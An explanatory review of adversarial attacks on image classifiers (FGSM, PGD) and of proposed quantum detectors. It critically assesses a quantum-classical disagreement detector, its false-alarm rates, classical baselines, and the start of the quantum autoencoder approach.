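# Quantum detection of adversarial perturbations: proposed mechanisms, false alarms and adaptive evasion

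## What adversarial perturbations are and how a quantum circuit reads an input

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixels of a picture and return a label. A person sees no difference between the original picture and the changed one, but the classifier switches to a wrong label, often with high confidence. Several research groups have proposed detecting such inputs with quantum circuits, which are the programs that run on a quantum computer.

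Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of that period, labelled correctly, and changed each pixel's value by 0.007 on the network's own numerical scale. That is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph a gibbon.

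Attack strength, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once. Whether a given ε counts as small depends on the images. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, nearly every pixel is either ink or blank. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argue that a classifier should cope with an ε of 0.25, since people can still read the altered digits easily. The same ε would badly distort a photograph, so results from detectors tested at the same ε on different datasets are not directly comparable.

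### Two gradient attacks

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the model gives little weight to the correct label y for the input x. An attacker runs the same machinery in the other direction, leaving θ alone and changing x so that the loss rises. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the sign of each entry:

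x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack raises a pixel by ε if brightening it increases the loss and lowers it by ε if darkening it does. This takes one gradient computation. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the method was designed for speed and does not search for the smallest change that works. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9 percent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 percent.

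Such small changes suffice mostly because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. For a 28 by 28 image, n is 784, so an ε of 0.1 shifts the sum by 78.4 times the average weight size. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size they typically shift the sum by only ε·m·√n, which is 28 times less. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are designed to be close to linear so that they are easy to train, and the success of FGSM is decent evidence for that view.

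Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step, so the path can bend, unlike FGSM's straight line. PGD usually starts at a random point within the permitted range. Without the random start, it is the basic iterative method (BIM), a name common in the quantum literature.

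Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. The difference between FGSM and PGD also matters for detectors. FGSM changes practically every pixel by the full ε, so its perturbation is about as large overall as ε allows, whereas PGD can change many pixels by less. Testing a detector only against FGSM therefore probably means testing it on the more conspicuous of the two attacks.

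### What the attacker knows

Both formulas require the gradient, so the attacker needs the model to compute them. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Even so, recent techniques can fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. NIST's white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

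An attacker without access to the target model can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and send them to the target. An adversarial example transfers if it succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on. Transfer is common, but its rate varies between models. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it between an ordinary network and one they had trained to resist attack. The resistant network misclassified 19.6 percent of the examples built on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9 percent of those built on the resistant one. Using a second model to detect adversarial examples therefore relies on transfer failing.

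### Detecting and hardening

One of the two broad ways to respond is hardening, which changes the model so that it gives the right answer despite the perturbation. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their deeper network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. NIST notes that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and requires more computation.

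A detector leaves the model unchanged. It accepts an input or flags it as possibly adversarial, but does not supply the correct label. Someone else must decide how to handle flagged inputs, for example by refusing them or sending them to a person. Hardening and detection can be used together, but a good result for one is not evidence for the other. The quantum literature contains plenty of work on both hardening and detection.

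A detector can err by flagging a clean input or by accepting an adversarial one. Suppose someone tests a detector on 1,000 clean inputs and 200 adversarial ones, with these results:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Adversarial inputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5 percent. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80 percent. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100 percent. A single accuracy figure is not much better, since this detector is right on 92.5 percent of the inputs, but one that accepts everything would be right on 83 percent.

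### Loading an image into qubits

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, has a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers called amplitudes and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and the measurement destroys the original state. Measuring n qubits has 2ⁿ possible outcomes, each with its own amplitude, and the squared sizes of all the amplitudes add up to 1. Gates are reversible operations that change these amplitudes before measurement.

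A quantum circuit cannot take in a picture directly. Somebody has to choose a rule that turns the pixel values into a quantum state, a step that IBM's *Data encoding* also calls loading. Amplitude encoding is the rule most relevant here. It writes the pixel values in a list, divides them by the list's length ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of squares), and uses the results as amplitudes:

|x⟩ = (1/‖x‖) · Σᵢ xᵢ |i⟩

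A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels. Nine qubits have only 512 amplitudes, but ten have 1,024, so the image fits in ten qubits with the remaining 240 amplitudes set to zero.

For example, two qubits can hold a four-pixel picture with values 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0 as 0.6|01⟩ + 0.8|10⟩, because the squares of the values already add up to 1. An attacker with an ε of 0.1 could change the values to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The new list has length 1.039, and dividing by it gives amplitudes of roughly 0.10, 0.48, 0.87 and 0.10.

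Ten qubits can encode 784 pixel values, but nobody can read those values back out. Measuring the clean four-pixel state directly returns only a pixel position, |01⟩ with probability 36 percent or |10⟩ with probability 64 percent, and destroys the state. Dividing by ‖x‖ also discards overall brightness, so a picture and a copy at half the brightness become the same state. Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) report in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* that the depth of a general loading circuit, meaning the number of gate steps in sequence, is proportional to the number of pixels, though approximation or special structure in the data can reduce it. They also describe an alternative that gives each pixel its own qubit and stores the value as an angle. That circuit is shallow, but it would need 784 qubits for an MNIST digit.

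### A variational quantum classifier

A variational quantum classifier is a quantum circuit with adjustable gates, trained to output a class label for an input encoded as a quantum state. *Circuit-centric quantum classifiers* (2018) describes a typical design, in which one circuit loads the input, a second circuit with trainable parameters transforms the state, and a measurement of a single qubit gives the prediction.

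The trainable circuit consists of layers that repeat the same pattern. In the design that Lu and colleagues use, each layer rotates every qubit by three angles, which are learned in training, and then applies a series of controlled-NOT gates, each of which flips one qubit if another is 1. These gates entangle the qubits, so that no qubit's state can be fully described separately from the others. This lets a single output depend on information from different parts of the image. To distinguish the digits 1 and 9, Lu and colleagues shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels, so that eight qubits held the data and a ninth served as output. Ten layers on nine qubits give 270 angles. An ordinary computer adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, as in training a neural network, and the trained classifier was right on about 98 percent of test images.

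Each run of the circuit, called a shot, ends with a measurement of the output qubit that yields a 0 or a 1. The classifier's label is the outcome with the higher probability. On a real device, the only way to estimate that probability is to repeat the whole procedure, including loading the input, and count the outcomes. After 1,000 shots, an estimate of a true probability of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.015, and resolving finer differences takes many more shots. Much published work, including that of Lu and colleagues, simulates the circuit on ordinary computers, where the exact probabilities are available. These results describe an ideal device with unlimited shots.

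### How alike two quantum states are

Several of the proposed detectors compare quantum states. The usual measure of likeness is fidelity, a number from 0 to 1. For two states |φ⟩ and |ψ⟩ that encode inputs on a noiseless device, it is the squared overlap

F = |⟨φ|ψ⟩|²

where ⟨φ|ψ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching amplitudes (for real amplitudes, the ordinary dot product). Identical states have fidelity 1, and states with no overlap have fidelity 0. For the four-pixel picture and its perturbed version the overlap is 0.981 and the fidelity 0.963. Some authors leave out the square, as *Theory of quantum system certification* (2020) warns, and *Optimal Trace Distance and Fidelity Estimations for Pure Quantum States* (2024) is a case in point. By their convention the same pair scores 0.981. Fidelity below always means the squared form.

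Trace distance, also from 0 to 1, answers a more practical question. Take any measurement with two outcomes, "yes" and "no", and compare how often each of the two states produces a "yes". The trace distance T is the largest gap that any such measurement can achieve. If someone prepares one of two states with equal probability and hands over a single copy, the best possible strategy identifies it correctly with probability ½(1 + T). At T = 0 that is a coin toss. For noiseless states the two measures determine each other:

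T = √(1 − F)

The quantum states encoding the two four-pixel pictures have a trace distance of 0.19, so even an ideal measurement on a single copy identifies the right picture only about 60 percent of the time.

Calculating fidelity from a formula requires knowing the amplitudes, but the SWAP test estimates it from the states themselves. The circuit, described by Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues in *Quantum fingerprinting*, acts on the two states together with one extra qubit, which starts as |0⟩.

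1. A Hadamard gate puts the extra qubit into an equal mixture of amplitudes, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.
2. A controlled swap exchanges the two states if the extra qubit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. The result is (|0⟩|φ⟩|ψ⟩ + |1⟩|ψ⟩|φ⟩)/√2.
3. A second Hadamard gate on the extra qubit recombines the two branches into ½|0⟩(|φ⟩|ψ⟩ + |ψ⟩|φ⟩) + ½|1⟩(|φ⟩|ψ⟩ − |ψ⟩|φ⟩).
4. A measurement of the extra qubit gives 1 with probability ½ − ½F.

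If the two states are identical, the difference in the second bracket is zero and the outcome 1 never occurs on an error-free device. If they have no overlap, it occurs half the time. To estimate F, one runs the test repeatedly, doubles the share of 1s and subtracts the result from 1. The four-pixel pair would give a 1 in about 18 of 1,000 runs. Each run uses up both states, so each needs freshly loaded copies. For two MNIST digits, the circuit uses 21 qubits.

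### Quantum classifiers are fooled too

Running on qubits does not make a classifier immune to adversarial perturbations. When Lu and colleagues attacked their simulated quantum classifier for 1s and 9s, five BIM steps made it misclassify every test image, while the average fidelity between clean and perturbed states stayed above 0.73. Random noise did far less harm, with accuracy falling gradually and roughly linearly as fidelity dropped. A single FGSM step of 0.03 also brought accuracy to zero, at an average fidelity of 0.901. Their version of FGSM applies this step to the entries of the encoded state rather than to pixel values. With 256 entries, a typical one is only about 0.06, so the step is larger than it looks.

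The result also holds without that detail and with encodings other than amplitude encoding. *Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning* (Wendlinger and Tscharke, 2024), a worked tutorial, perturbs the pixels themselves. Its eight-qubit classifier uses the pixel values to set the angles of its gates, and it classifies small pictures of four symbols with 98 percent accuracy on held-out images. PGD at an ε of 0.1 reduces its accuracy on the training images to about 10 percent. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that several other designs, including quantum kernel methods, have the same vulnerability, to a degree that depends on the encoding and the circuit.

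Adversarial examples built on classical models transfer only partially to quantum ones. Lu and colleagues built examples that cut the accuracy of two classical neural networks to 1 percent or less, then gave the same examples to a quantum classifier with a clean accuracy of 92 percent. It still labelled between 52 and 68 percent of them correctly, depending on the attack and the classical network used. The largest drop, 40 percentage points, came from FGSM at a strength of 0.3. Counting that whole drop as transfer probably overstates the effect, since 0.3 is a large change even for MNIST and some of the errors may come from general damage to the image.

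### The common form of the proposals

The quantum detectors in the literature use different circuits but follow the same steps. They encode the input x in a quantum state, run a circuit on it, and compute a score s(x) from the measurement results. They flag the input if the score falls on the suspicious side of a threshold τ. The score may measure how much a quantum classifier's answer differs from a classical one's. It may be the fidelity between the encoded input and the version restored by a quantum autoencoder, a circuit trained to compress typical inputs into fewer qubits. Or it may come from a quantum kernel, which measures the similarity between the input and known examples using the states that encode them.

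One can choose the threshold τ independently of the circuit. Setting τ so that it flags 5 percent of a large set of clean inputs gives a false-positive rate of about 5 percent on similar data, however good or bad the score s is. The true-positive rate at that threshold then measures how well the score detects adversarial inputs. The score need not come from a quantum computer, so a classical score can be tested the same way, on the same inputs and at the same false-positive rate.

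## Comparing the answers of a quantum and a classical classifier

The most direct way to use a quantum circuit as a detector is to run a quantum classifier alongside a classical one and compare their answers. The detector flags the input if the two labels differ and accepts it if they match. West, Erfani and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) proposed this rule in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale*. West and Erfani (2023) explain in *Using quantum computing to protect AI from attack*, a plain-language account of the work, that the two networks should make the same predictions under normal conditions and different ones under attack.

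This detector's score takes only two values, because the two classifiers' labels either match or differ, so there is no threshold to adjust. Its false-positive and true-positive rates depend entirely on how the two classifiers behave.

### Attacks that transfer in one direction

The proposal came from a large set of transfer experiments on four image datasets. MNIST has ten classes, as does Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), which contains pictures of clothing in the same 28 by 28 pixel format. West and colleagues used only the ships and trucks from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. The task for Celeb-A, a collection of face photographs, was to decide whether the person has black hair.

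They trained two classical networks on each collection. ConvNet is a five-layer convolutional network with about a million parameters, and ResNet18 is a standard image classifier with about ten million. The quantum classifiers used amplitude encoding, with 10 qubits for the grey-scale images and 12 for the colour images, which have 3,072 values each. Their circuits had 200, 500 or 1,000 layers of rotations and entangling gates, and names such as QVC200 and QVC500 give the number of layers. On 10 qubits, QVC500 has only 15,000 parameters. They measured one qubit per class and took the class with the highest average reading as the label. They simulated the quantum circuits on ordinary computers, without noise.

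The attacks were PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and needs no tuning. West and colleagues built each attack with full access to one network and then tested the other networks on the same perturbed images. Each curve of accuracy against attack strength comes from 250 attacked test images.

Attacks built on ConvNet quickly destroyed the accuracy of both ConvNet and ResNet, despite their different architectures, but QVC200 kept reasonable accuracy even at attack strengths above 0.2. Attacks built on QVC200 ruined its own accuracy, affected QVC500 to a lesser degree, and also fooled both classical networks. The results were much the same for all three attacks. The detector relies on this asymmetry, because an attacker who works only with a classical network should fool that network and leave the quantum one mostly unaffected.

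### The explanation from learned features

West and colleagues examined the perturbations that PGD produced at a strength of 0.1. On the classical networks, these were fine, busy patterns that mean nothing to a person. On QVC500, they were large shapes that made the picture look more like another class. One perturbation filled the gap between trouser legs, and others added sleeves to a T-shirt or removed them from a jumper. On the face photographs, the attack lightened or darkened the hair.

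These pictures fit a common conjecture about transfer, described in the review *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023). A non-robust feature is a pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label on clean images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Different networks trained on the same data tend to find the same non-robust features, so an attack on one network works on the others. On this account, quantum classifiers depend much less on such features, so an attack that targets those features fails against them. The account also holds that an attack on a quantum classifier actually moves the image towards another class, so it works on classical networks as well.

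West and colleagues go further and suggest that quantum classifiers may use "classically intractable" features. West and Erfani similarly write that classical computers have no access to the features that generic quantum models use. The experiments can't support this stronger claim, because ordinary computers simulated every circuit and computed the gradients for attacking it. A classical computer can easily compute whatever features a circuit of 10 or 12 qubits has learned.

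Attacks can also transfer unequally between classical networks. In the experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks built on the adversarially trained network transferred better than attacks built on the ordinary one. West and colleagues note that adversarially trained classical networks are known to yield more meaningful perturbations, and their own adversarially trained ConvNet showed hints of this. Surprisingly, their quantum classifiers behaved this way after ordinary training. Adversarial training added very little to the quantum classifiers' resistance to classical attacks.

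### The detection test

West and colleagues tested the disagreement rule on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, mixing attack types and strengths. They report the counts for FMNIST:

| Pair of networks | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNet and QVC500 | 227 of 1,000 | 736 of 1,000 |
| ResNet and QVC500 | 234 of 1,000 | 795 of 1,000 |

The rule separates the two groups, whose rates differ by 51 percentage points for ConvNet and 56 for ResNet. But it flags more than a fifth of all clean images, far too many for most uses, especially where attacks are rare. West and colleagues describe the scheme as only conceptual for now. They blame the false alarms on the quantum classifier's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unperturbed images) and say that a practical version would need quantum networks with a clean accuracy close to 100 percent.

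### How clean errors become false alarms

Some arithmetic confirms that diagnosis and shows how demanding the requirement is. Let e_q be the share of clean images that the quantum classifier mislabels, e_c the share that the classical one mislabels, and b the share that both mislabel. When both are right, their labels match. When exactly one is wrong, their labels differ, and this happens on a share e_q + e_c − 2b of the images. When both are wrong, they may have picked the same wrong label or two different ones. The false-positive rate (FPR) therefore satisfies

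e_q + e_c − 2b ≤ FPR ≤ e_q + e_c − b

The overlap b can't be negative, and it can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates. Putting in these extremes gives limits that depend only on the two error rates:

|e_q − e_c| ≤ FPR ≤ e_q + e_c

On FMNIST, West and colleagues give clean accuracies of 93.2 percent for ConvNet, 90 percent for ResNet and 74 percent for QVC500. The false-positive rate for ConvNet and QVC500 must then lie between 19.2 and 32.8 percent, and the measured rate was 22.7 percent. For ResNet the limits are 16 and 36 percent, and the measured rate was 23.4 percent. The same calculation works for the other collections:

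| Images | ConvNet error | QVC500 error | Lowest possible FPR | Highest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| FMNIST | 6.8% | 26.0% | 19.2% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR, ships and trucks | 5.6% | 18.8% | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Celeb-A, black hair | 18.4% | 22.0% | 3.6% | 40.4% |

These limits are approximate, because the accuracies appear to come from sets of 250 images. At that sample size, an accuracy of 74 percent has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Even so, the lower limit on FMNIST is so high that only a better quantum classifier could make this pair useful, however the labels are compared.

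The measured rate is also lower than the roughly 29 to 31 percent expected if the two networks made their mistakes independently, so they probably find many of the same images hard. ConvNet mislabelled 6.8 percent of the images. If the accuracies are right, both networks mislabelled at least 5 percent of the images, and ConvNet correctly labelled about 190 to 210 of the 227 that were falsely flagged. Most of these false alarms would therefore have delayed a correct answer, though those on images that ConvNet got wrong might be useful.

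Even if the quantum classifier made no mistakes (e_q = 0), the detector would flag every clean image that ConvNet misclassifies, a false-positive rate of 6.8 percent. If the quantum classifier were exactly as accurate as ConvNet, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 13.6 percent, depending on how often the two make the same mistakes. The detector therefore works best when the networks make the same mistakes on clean images but different ones on attacked images. These requirements probably conflict, because networks that have learned similar features are likely to share both kinds of mistake.

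It's also unclear whether a more accurate quantum classifier would keep its resistance to classical attacks. West and colleagues attribute part of classical networks' high accuracy to non-robust features. A quantum classifier might reach similar accuracy by learning the same features, and classical attacks would then work on it. Adding layers hasn't answered the question, because QVC200 and QVC500 have the same clean accuracy on FMNIST.

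### Which attacks the rule can catch

An attacked image gets a flag only if the two networks end on different labels, whether or not either label is right. Suppose the attacker wants ConvNet to mislabel a picture of a shirt. There are several possible outcomes:

| ConvNet's label | Quantum classifier's label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Flagged |
| Wrong | Wrong, but a different label | Flagged |
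| Wrong | The same wrong label | Accepted, and the attack succeeds |
| Right | Right | Accepted, and the attack has failed |
| Right | Wrong | Flagged, although the attack has failed |

A true-positive rate counts these cases together. Some of the 264 attacked images that the ConvNet pair accepted may have been harmless, because weak attacks leave ConvNet's label unchanged. Some of the 736 flags probably had little to do with the attack, since QVC500 mislabels a quarter of clean images. West and colleagues give no breakdown, so the number of successful attacks that escaped detection is unknown.

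The quantum classifier's accuracy also limits how many attacks the detector catches. If an attack always fooled ConvNet and never affected QVC500, the rule would catch the 74 percent of images that QVC500 labels correctly, plus those on which the two networks chose different wrong labels. With only two classes, as in the ship and truck task, there is only one wrong label, so any attack that fools ConvNet escapes detection whenever the quantum classifier is also wrong.

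An attack built on the quantum classifier can fool both networks, so attackers can exploit the asymmetry too. The rule works best against attackers who don't have a quantum classifier or don't think to use one.

### Whether the asymmetry holds for other circuits

Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, re-examined the asymmetry with much smaller models. They made a dataset of 16-by-16-pixel pictures of four simple symbols, including a minus and a plus. Meaningful perturbations are easy to describe for such pictures. For example, adding a vertical bar to a minus turns it into a plus.

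The comparison included two quantum classifiers, each with 8 qubits and 32 layers, and two classical networks. One quantum classifier used amplitude encoding, as in the Melbourne experiments. The other used re-upload encoding, which multiplies each pixel value by a trainable weight and uses the result to set the angle of a gate. The circuit encodes the whole image this way three times. The first classical network was a convolutional network with one convolutional layer and about 1,000 parameters. The second was a "Fourier network", which adds up sine and cosine waves of the input. A re-upload circuit's output is mathematically a sum of this kind, so the Fourier network serves as a classical imitation of it. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out images during training, apart from some loss of accuracy in re-upload circuits trained with an extra penalty.

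Wendlinger and colleagues then built PGD attacks on 100 images per model at a strength of 0.1 and tested each set on all the other models. Attacks built on the Fourier network cut the re-upload circuit's accuracy by about 50 percentage points, so a quantum classifier can be quite vulnerable to attacks from a classical model. The amplitude-encoding circuit resisted attacks built on every other model, which agrees with West and colleagues' results. But attacks built on that circuit failed on every other model, whereas in West and colleagues' experiments, attacks built on quantum classifiers fooled the classical networks.

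The perturbations also looked different. Attacks on the amplitude-encoding circuit scattered changes across the whole picture, while attacks on the classical networks stayed closer to where a bar would change the symbol. This is nearly the reverse of what West and colleagues saw, and is evidence against the idea that quantum classifiers naturally learn more meaningful features.

Wendlinger and colleagues retrained the re-upload circuit with a penalty on large encoding weights, a form of regularisation. They measured the effect with a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. After 20 passes through the training data, the bound was about 73 without the penalty and 18 or 13.5 with it, depending on the penalty's strength. The bounds for the classical networks were 20 and 25. With the penalty, the circuit resisted attacks from the Fourier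 network better, and attacks built on the circuit fooled the Fourier network more often. The change in training thus moved a quantum classifier towards the asymmetry that West and colleagues had observed. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that readers should treat the suspected quantum supremacy in robustness with caution.

The two studies differ in too many ways for one to refute the other. West and colleagues used larger images, much deeper circuits and far bigger classical networks, and their quantum classifiers were considerably less accurate. One result from Wendlinger and colleagues' smaller study is still encouraging for the detector, because their amplitude-encoding circuit was nearly perfect on clean images and also resisted classical attacks. High accuracy and resistance can therefore occur together, at least on a very easy task. If both classifiers misclassify at most 1 percent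 of clean images, the disagreement rule flags at most 2 percent of them. Wendlinger and colleagues did not test the circuit as a detector.

Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, trained amplitude-encoding circuits to recognise how a radio signal carries its information. They found the Melbourne asymmetry again: attacks designed against the quantum classifier also fooled a convolutional network, but attacks designed against that network mostly failed on the quantum classifier. The asymmetry persisted with an approximate encoding that needs fewer resources and with simulated noise, although both lowered clean accuracy. Khatun, Karim and Usman (2026), in *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection*, report that a different circuit design, also with amplitude encoding, keeps high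 accuracy against attacks transferred from classical models. Muhammad Usman co-wrote both papers and the original proposal, so neither is a fully independent replication.

*RobQuNNs* (El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues, 2024) reports a different result for quanvolutional networks. These networks pass an image through a small quantum circuit in patches of 2 by 2 pixels, with each pixel value setting the angle of a gate. A classical layer then assigns the label. On MNIST, FGSM examples transferred well in both directions, and slightly better from the classical network to the quantum one. Some of this transfer may be because both models ended in the same kind of classical layer, which was the only part trained.

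In the older experiment by Lu and colleagues, classically generated adversarial examples fooled an amplitude-encoding classifier only sometimes, which can be described as partial transfer or partial resistance. *Adversarially Robust Quantum Transfer Learning* (2025) contrasts earlier evidence that classical attacks transfer to quantum classifiers with the more optimistic findings from Melbourne.

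| Study | How the image enters the circuit | Attacks built on classical models | Attacks built on quantum models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Amplitudes | Partly fool the quantum model | Not tried on classical models |
| West and colleagues | Amplitudes | Mostly fail | Fool classical models |
| Wu and colleagues | Amplitudes | Mostly fail | Fool the classical model |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Amplitudes | Fail | Fail |
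| Wendlinger and colleagues | Gate angles, re-upload | Fool the quantum model | Partly succeed, more so with regularisation |
| El Maouaki and colleagues | Gate angles, in patches | Fool the quantum model | Fool the classical model slightly less |

The encoding seems to matter more than the presence of qubits. Resistance to classical attacks appears mainly with amplitude encoding, and there is a possible reason that has little to do with quantum physics. Gates act linearly on the amplitudes, and the average reading of a measured qubit is quadratic in them. The score for class k in an amplitude-encoding classifier therefore always has the form

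z_k(x) = xᵀ M_k x / ‖x‖²

where M_k is a fixed table of numbers that the trained gates determine. This is a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixels, divided by overall brightness squared. A deep convolutional network computes something very different, with many layers of local filters, so it would not be surprising if attacks on one failed on the other. A good control experiment would be to train a classical classifier of this quadratic form and see whether it resists the same attacks. The Fourier network provides such a control for re-upload circuits, but Wendlinger and colleagues note that researchers have done relatively little work on classical counterparts of amplitude-encoding circuits.

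A quantum classifier that resists transferred attacks may still be vulnerable to direct ones. Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, attacked quantum classifiers directly with FGSM and PGD. Amplitude encoding gave the best clean accuracy, 92.6 percent on MNIST, but its accuracy collapsed under attack. The quantum models were also substantially more vulnerable to these attacks than a comparable classical network.

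### Two classical networks as the detector

The disagreement rule requires two classifiers that are accurate on clean images and that an attack does not fool in the same way. Neither has to be quantum, and researchers had tried the rule with classical pairs before the Melbourne proposal.

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, paired networks with different structures. For MNIST they used a convolutional network and a fully connected one, and for all ten classes of CIFAR they used the image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet50. Each network outputs a probability for every class, and they trained a third classifier to decide from both sets of probabilities whether the input was adversarial. This keeps information that comparing labels alone would discard, such as a sharp drop in one network's confidence.

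Their test sets were about half clean and half attacked, with the attacker targeting one of the two networks at random. Against four gradient-based attacks, the detector correctly classified 91 to 93 percent of inputs as clean or attacked. The FMNIST counts from West and colleagues give a detection accuracy of about 75 percent with ConvNet and 78 percent with ResNet. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the networks' accuracy on clean images. The two MNIST networks had error rates of 2.4 and 3.4 percent, so even a rule that flagged every disagreement would have caused false alarms on at most 5.8 percent of clean images.

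The comparison is still unfair. Monteiro and colleagues trained their detector on examples of the attack it would face, although accuracy mostly stayed near 90 percent when they trained on one gradient attack and tested on another. They also strengthened each attack only until the target network made a mistake. Such minimal attacks may be relatively easy to detect through disagreement between networks, although Monteiro and colleagues regard them as the hardest to detect. A perturbation that barely fools one network is less likely to fool another. This might also explain why the pairs used by Monteiro and colleagues worked so well, even though West and colleagues saw attacks transfer easily from ConvNet to ResNet.

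In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022) used the same label-disagreement rule as the Melbourne group, but with two classical networks. They trained one on ordinary images and the other on images cut into four or nine overlapping segments and rearranged in a fixed order, so that it had to classify without the usual layout. With nine segments, the pair detected 84 percent of PGD examples on MNIST, 77 percent on CIFAR-10 and 87 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attacker in these tests knew only about the first network.

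Alam and colleagues' false-positive rates are harder to interpret. For PGD, they report 12 percent on MNIST, 28 percent on CIFAR-10 and 36 percent on CIFAR-100. Yet the two MNIST networks can disagree on at most 2.5 percent of clean images, the sum of their error rates. The reported MNIST rate also varies between 11 and 19 percent depending on the attack, although the attack doesn't affect the clean images. They must have calculated these rates on some other set of images, perhaps by counting failed attacks as clean.

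Their experiments show that not every pair of classical networks can detect attacks this way. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values ended up very similar internally, so an attack on one will probably fool the other. Cutting the images into nine segments instead of four made the second network less similar to the first and caught more attacks, but it also lowered accuracy and raised false alarms. Suppressing the parameters most important to the first network led to the same trade-off. The quantum detector faces this trade-off too, and its low accuracy on clean inputs puts it in a poor position.

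None of these studies compares a quantum-classical pair with a classical pair on the same images and attacks. West and colleagues could easily have done so, since they had already trained ConvNet and ResNet on FMNIST, along with adversarially trained versions of ConvNet. By the error limits above, ConvNet and ResNet would disagree on between 3.2 and 16.8 percent of clean images, a lower rate than either quantum pair achieved. They would probably miss more attacks, because attacks transfer well between them. An ordinary ConvNet paired with an adversarially trained one would be a stronger classical baseline, because attacks are already known to transfer better in one direction than the other between such networks.

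## Measuring how well a quantum autoencoder compresses the input

The disagreement rule raises so many false alarms because the quantum classifier mislabels many clean images. A quantum autoencoder, which compresses typical inputs into fewer qubits, can score an input by how well it compresses, without labeling it. A detector can then flag inputs that compress badly as suspicious.

Romero, Olson and Aspuru-Guzik (2016) introduced the quantum autoencoder in *Quantum autoencoders for efficient compression of quantum data* as a way to save quantum memory, and its use as a detector came later. In their first test, they trained it on six simulated states of the hydrogen molecule, compressing four qubits to two or to one, and then tested it on 44 others.

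### The encoder, the trash qubits and the decoder

Suppose the input occupies n qubits and the autoencoder keeps k of them.

1. The encoder U, a circuit with adjustable gates, acts on all n qubits.
2. The n − k qubits that the autoencoder does not keep, known as the trash qubits, are replaced with fresh qubits in the state |0⟩.
3. The decoder acts on the k kept qubits and the fresh ones. It is the encoder run backwards, so it has no parameters of its own.

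If the trash qubits all end up as 0, replacing them changes nothing, so the decoder exactly undoes the encoder. Romero and colleagues show that this is also the only way to restore the input perfectly. Training therefore needs only the encoder. It raises the average, over the training inputs, of the encoding fidelity F(x), the fidelity between the trash qubits and the all-zero state. For a new input, F(x) serves as the anomaly score.

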